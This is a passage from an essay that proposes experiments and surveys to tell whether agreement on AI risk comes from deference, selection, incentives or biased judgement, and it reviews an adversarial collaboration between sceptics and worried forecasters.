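| Conformity | People answer differently when nobody can identify them | People who defer believe what they say, so they answer the same way |
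| Selection | Newcomers already hold the view, and outsiders paid to study the arguments don't adopt it | Conformity changes people after they join |
| Incentives | People's views move after they change jobs | The questions are as hard in the new job as in the old one |
| Trapped priors | Each side judges the same flaw more harshly in the other side's argument, even anonymously | People who only want to fit in have no reason to do this in private |
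| Difficulty | Comparable groups make just as many mistakes | Social causes should affect some groups more than others |

None of these tests separates the causes perfectly. A researcher might give a milder answer under her own name because she fears her employer, which is a matter of incentives, rather than because she wants her friends to like her. The tests also have to measure how large each effect is. If showing authors' names changes the average score by only one point out of 100, readers do defer to famous writers, but too little to matter much.

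### A forum trial without names and scores

LessWrong could randomly assign each new comment thread to one of four versions. For the first two days, readers would see authors' names and running scores, only the names, only the scores, or neither. Independent judges, who see no names or scores, would rate the reasoning in each comment. Researchers would then rank the comments by votes and by the judges' ratings, and record the difference between each comment's two ranks.

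If the readers' and judges' rankings are closer in threads without names, readers had been giving commenters with strong reputations more credit than the judges thought their comments deserved. If the rankings are closer in threads without scores, readers had been copying earlier votes.

The trial has to be large enough to detect a modest effect, such as 0.2 standard deviations. (If the gaps between ranks have a standard deviation of 10 places, that is a change of 2 places.) Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it exists. The number of comments needed in each arm of the trial is then

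n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many comments.

This assumes that comments are independent, but comments in the same thread share a topic and many of the same readers. With *m* comments per thread and a correlation of ρ between them, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many comments. For 20 comments per thread and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so each arm needs about 770 comments, or 39 threads.

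The same 1,540 comments can test both names and scores, because half of the threads lack names and half lack scores. To test whether names and scores do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects, the trial would need about 6,100 comments to detect a difference of the same size. A trial with only 100 comments in each arm would miss the 0.2 effect about five times in six, so a null result would be weak evidence that there is no effect.

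Regular readers can recognise one another's style, and replies often reveal who wrote a comment, so the trial would probably underestimate the effect of names. Without scores to guide them to what is worth reading, readers may also waste their votes on whatever comes first. Judges who are AI safety researchers may share the readers' prejudices, while outsiders may miss technical mistakes. Using both would at least show where they differ.

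Even a clear result would apply only to votes on comments. Funders and job-seekers may defer more than voters do, because they have more at stake and less time to check, or they may defer less, because a mistake would harm them more.

### A survey of impressions, beliefs and sources

A survey could ask people what their independent impression is, what belief they would act on after considering other people's opinions, and which people and texts influenced each. Clarke and McCaffary's survey on AI timelines asked people whom they deferred to, but the answers can't show how much deference changed their views.

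Five researchers might have independent impressions of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75% about some danger, then state beliefs of 25%, 28%, 30%, 32% and 35% after hearing one another's views. Both sets average 30%, but the range has shrunk from 70 points to 10. An outsider who saw only the stated beliefs would think that five people had separately reached almost the same answer. If the impressions had also run from 25% to 35%, the agreement would have come from something other than hearing one another's views, such as recruitment or an essay all five had read. The question about sources would help distinguish these causes.

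The main weakness of surveying people's independent impressions is that they can't forget what their colleagues think. After five years in the field, much of a person's own impression comes from other people. Surveys could partly avoid this by asking about something nobody has discussed yet, such as a paper published that morning. People may also exaggerate how much they thought for themselves.

A narrower range also doesn't prove that deference did harm, since people may have moved towards someone who was right. The survey should therefore include questions that resolve within a year, so that researchers can score the impressions and the final beliefs separately.

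To test for conformity, researchers could tell a random half of the survey's respondents that their answers will be published under their names, and promise the rest anonymity. In a field this small, though, an employer and a job title may be enough to identify someone, so cautious people won't trust the promise.

Researchers can ask a sensitive question without learning anyone's answer. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My colleagues exaggerate the danger of AI." If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. But hiding individual answers makes the estimate very imprecise. With 200 people in each half and a standard deviation of one statement, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

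The survey could also test for trapped priors. Researchers would write two versions of an argument with the same missing step, one concluding that AI will probably cause a catastrophe and the other that it probably won't. Each respondent would read one version, chosen at random, and mark any mistakes. If people on both sides find the gap mostly when they disagree with the conclusion, even though their answers are anonymous, loyalty to friends can't be the whole explanation. It is hard to make the flaw equally serious in both versions, so people with no opinion about AI should check them first.

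### People who join or leave AI companies

Researchers could ask several hundred people in AI safety the same confidential questions every six months and wait for some of them to change jobs. The best comparison group would be people who applied to the same companies and were narrowly rejected, since they probably had similar views and ambitions.

Suppose the people who got the jobs and the runners-up both start by giving AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A year later, those who got the jobs say 12% and the runners-up say 17%. News about AI could explain the 3-point drop that both groups share, but not the further 5-point drop among those who got the jobs.

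The 5 points could still come from something other than money. New employees see unpublished research, which may be reassuring, and they spend their days with colleagues who think the work should go ahead. If people's views shift between accepting an offer and their first day, unpublished research can't be the reason, because they haven't seen it yet. To test the effect of colleagues, researchers could also follow people who join nonprofits where colleagues are just as united but nobody owns shares.

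The questions should match what each person stands to gain. Shares mainly give employees a reason to believe that their own company should keep building, so researchers should ask them whether their own company ought to pause and whether its rivals should. If joining a company makes people more lenient towards it than towards similar companies, incentives are a likely explanation, though employees' greater knowledge of their own company's precautions could also explain it.

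Evidence from people who leave is harder to interpret, because many leave after their views have changed. Repeated surveys would show whether the change in views or the departure came first. Some people keep their shares when they leave, so comparing them with people who sold could separate the effect of shares from the effect of a salary.

The study would probably have to run for years. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 people who moved and 63 who didn't. If 300 people took part and a tenth of them changed jobs in the relevant way each year, reaching 63 moves would take just over two years. The people who most fear being identified, whose private views matter most, might also refuse to join.

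### Old disputes, without the endings

A study of archived disputes could avoid relying on cases that critics chose because they ended badly. Researchers would set a rule for choosing disputes, such as including every LessWrong post that was curated by staff in certain years, drew a serious objection, and made a claim that has since proved true or false. Assistants would remove names and anything that revealed the outcome. One group of raters would then look for signs of each cause, such as people citing a person instead of a reason, while another group worked out who had been right. Researchers would combine the two sets of ratings only after both were complete.

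Comparing the community's mistakes with its correct judgments would show whether deference is more common when the community is wrong. If raters found signs of deference in 60% of the mistakes and 40% of the correct judgments, the researchers would need about 100 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It could be difficult to find about 200 settled disputes, and none of them can be about whether AI will cause extinction.

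Raters also have to agree on what deference looks like. Two raters who each see it in 30% of disputes would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.3² + 0.7²). If they actually agree 79% of the time, that is only half of the possible improvement over chance, which would be a reason to write clearer instructions before going further.

Even with the names removed, anyone who follows AI could guess how a 2008 argument about whether computing power matters turned out. The researchers could ask raters to guess each outcome and exclude the disputes where most guessed correctly. Raters from outside AI would know fewer of the outcomes, but they would also understand fewer of the references. The archive also lacks private documents, such as Dario Amodei's unreleased memo on computing power.

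The difficulty of a question is a likely confounder. People probably defer more on hard questions, and they also get more of them wrong, so deference would correlate with mistakes even if it caused none. Comparing disputes that raters consider equally hard would reduce this problem, though raters may misjudge how hard a question looked at the time.

### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The closest thing to a direct test so far is an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project.

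The project had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament. The other eleven were worried about AI and included safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

Participants read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, they had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

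The sceptics and the worried group barely changed their estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six credited how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out. One of the other three had learned more about how often species died out after humans appeared. A third group that answered the questions without joining the discussion would have helped separate the effects of the news and the arguments.

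After the tournament, critics suggested that the superforecasters never properly heard the case for worrying. Participants in the new study listed the three best arguments for each side, and the arguments they listed for the opposing side largely matched the ones that side listed for itself. Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues call this evidence "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, but "moderate" seems fairer with eleven people on each side.

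The match wasn't perfect. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' list omitted one of the worried group's main arguments, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The sceptics' own first argument was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

This test counts against only part of Shah's idea of one-sided reading. People who can repeat an opponent's argument may still look harder for flaws in it than in their own arguments, and nobody measured whether they did.

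**Did they expect different things to happen soon?** Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", events by 2030 that might change people's minds about the long-term risk. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world.

Two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, show how little even this would settle. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them by the deadline, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Combining their own forecasts gives the discovery a 22% chance, so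 the gap they should expect afterwards is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

This is only about one point smaller than before, so different expectations about the next few years explain little of the disagreement, at least for the events that participants thought of. Participants were not asked what they would believe if several surprising events happened together, which might change their beliefs much more.

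The two groups were surprisingly close on some questions about the distant future. The median probability that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. The sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of doing terrible harm within the next thousand years, such as causing extinction, halving the population or making most people miserable, and the worried group gave it 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

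The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and doubted arguments with many steps. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

A commenter asked whether the worried group trusts long theoretical arguments in general or only when they are about AI, since the second would look more like bias. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because there is no precedent to cite. Researchers could test this by giving both groups long arguments about a subject unrelated to AI, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest something similar.

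### What people said would change their minds

The worried group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether at least three of five researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would halve their estimates of the risk. If at least three did, the group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change, but it would rise if superforecasters became more worried.

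This could reflect deference to one's own side, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that new evidence had appeared. To help distinguish the two explanations, researchers could ask what participants would believe if the five changed their minds and gave reasons that the participants found unconvincing. Participants who would still change their own views a lot are relying on the people as well as their reasons.

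Participants weren't very good at predicting what would change their views. The worried group mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference, yet three of them lowered their estimates because of the political response. The group also estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if two AI disasters happened by 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. Their median was 37% in ten-minute forecasts, but 17% when they spent about an hour on the question, which was below where they had started. Some thought that early disasters would frighten governments into acting. It is therefore safer to follow people and see what changes their views than to ask them in advance.

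One of the forecasts can already help with this. Participants estimated the probability that AI would solve one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030. The median was 10% in the worried group and 20% among the sceptics. AI appears to have done so, since the list included the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved with AI in November 2026. Both groups therefore underestimated AI, but neither thought the question had much to do with extinction. The worried group had said their median probability of extinction would be 20% if AI solved one of the problems and about 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. Asking the 22 participants again now would show whether their estimates changed as little as they predicted.

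The earlier tournament can also be followed up, because more of its questions will resolve in 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, while educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. If difficulty is the cause, experts and superforecasters should score similarly, as they did here, but most of these questions weren't about AI. One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists by then. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

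The collaboration also resembles the test for selection in the table. The organisers paid sceptics to study the arguments, and the sceptics didn't adopt the conclusion. One commenter considered this an extremely strong sign that the case for worry isn't good enough, since superforecasters have good records and little to lose by changing their minds. But the organisers had chosen these sceptics because their estimates were low, and all of them had kept those estimates through months of debate in the tournament. Failing to persuade them is therefore much weaker evidence than failing to persuade people with no settled opinion. A better test would recruit such people at random, pay them to study both sides, and compare them with similar people who read about something else.

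It is also not unusual for a project like this to end without a winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a survey of scholars who had completed one, found that the most common result was a deeper understanding of the problem. The survey left out people who quit before finishing, so it may make such projects look more harmonious than they are.

### Natural experiments on the forum

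A natural experiment is a change that happens to affect some people or periods and not others, which allows a causal comparison. LessWrong's introduction of agreement votes is a promising natural experiment. The staff tested new voting systems in early 2022, including on *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022), and added agreement votes to all new comment threads that June. The Effective Altruism Forum added them about two months later.

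If readers had been using karma to punish opinions they disliked, unpopular but well-argued comments should have scored higher once readers could vote on agreement separately. Researchers could compare LessWrong with the Effective Altruism Forum during the two months when only LessWrong had agreement votes. If the average score of such comments rose from 3 points to 6 on LessWrong, and from 3 to 4 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the new votes would have raised scores by about 2 points. Judges would have to identify the unpopular comments from their content, because the older ones have no agreement votes.

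The short window helps because it ends before FTX collapsed and ChatGPT came out, both of which changed what people argued about. But many people use both forums, and the Effective Altruism Forum had already let some authors try the new votes. That forum also began promoting posts chosen by its staff around the time it adopted the votes, so a longer comparison would mix up the effects of the two changes. On LessWrong, a user reported a bug that seemed to let agreement scores affect the order of comments in some threads.

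Researchers could still check the predictions users made at the time. One user offered to bet that karma and agreement would continue to go together in most cases. Another feared that people would click "disagree" instead of writing their objections, which would make it harder to learn what the forum's readers know. A third said seeing large negative agreement scores on their own comments made them want to leave. If many dissenters left, the remaining unpopular comments might have higher scores only because the most unpopular writers had gone. Any study would therefore need to track who stopped commenting as well as how the scores changed.

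The karma rules allow another natural experiment. A normal vote adds one point if it comes from a user just below 1,000 karma and two points if it comes from a user who has just reached it. Those users are probably very similar, so whether a comment's first upvote adds one point or two is nearly random. If the score doesn't affect later votes, the two groups of comments should end up one point apart on average. A larger gap would mean that the extra point had attracted more votes, either because readers followed the higher score or because it moved the comment up the page.

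This would test for cascades without anyone adding fake votes, though only LessWrong's staff can see who voted for what. It would also need about 1,570 comments in each group to detect one further point of difference, if comment scores have a standard deviation of 10.

Authors need 2,000 karma to ban users from their frontpage posts, so researchers could compare authors just above and just below that threshold. If critics fear a ban, the authors above it should receive fewer objections. But commenters may not know an author's exact karma, and few authors will be near the threshold at any time, so the comparison would detect only a large effect.
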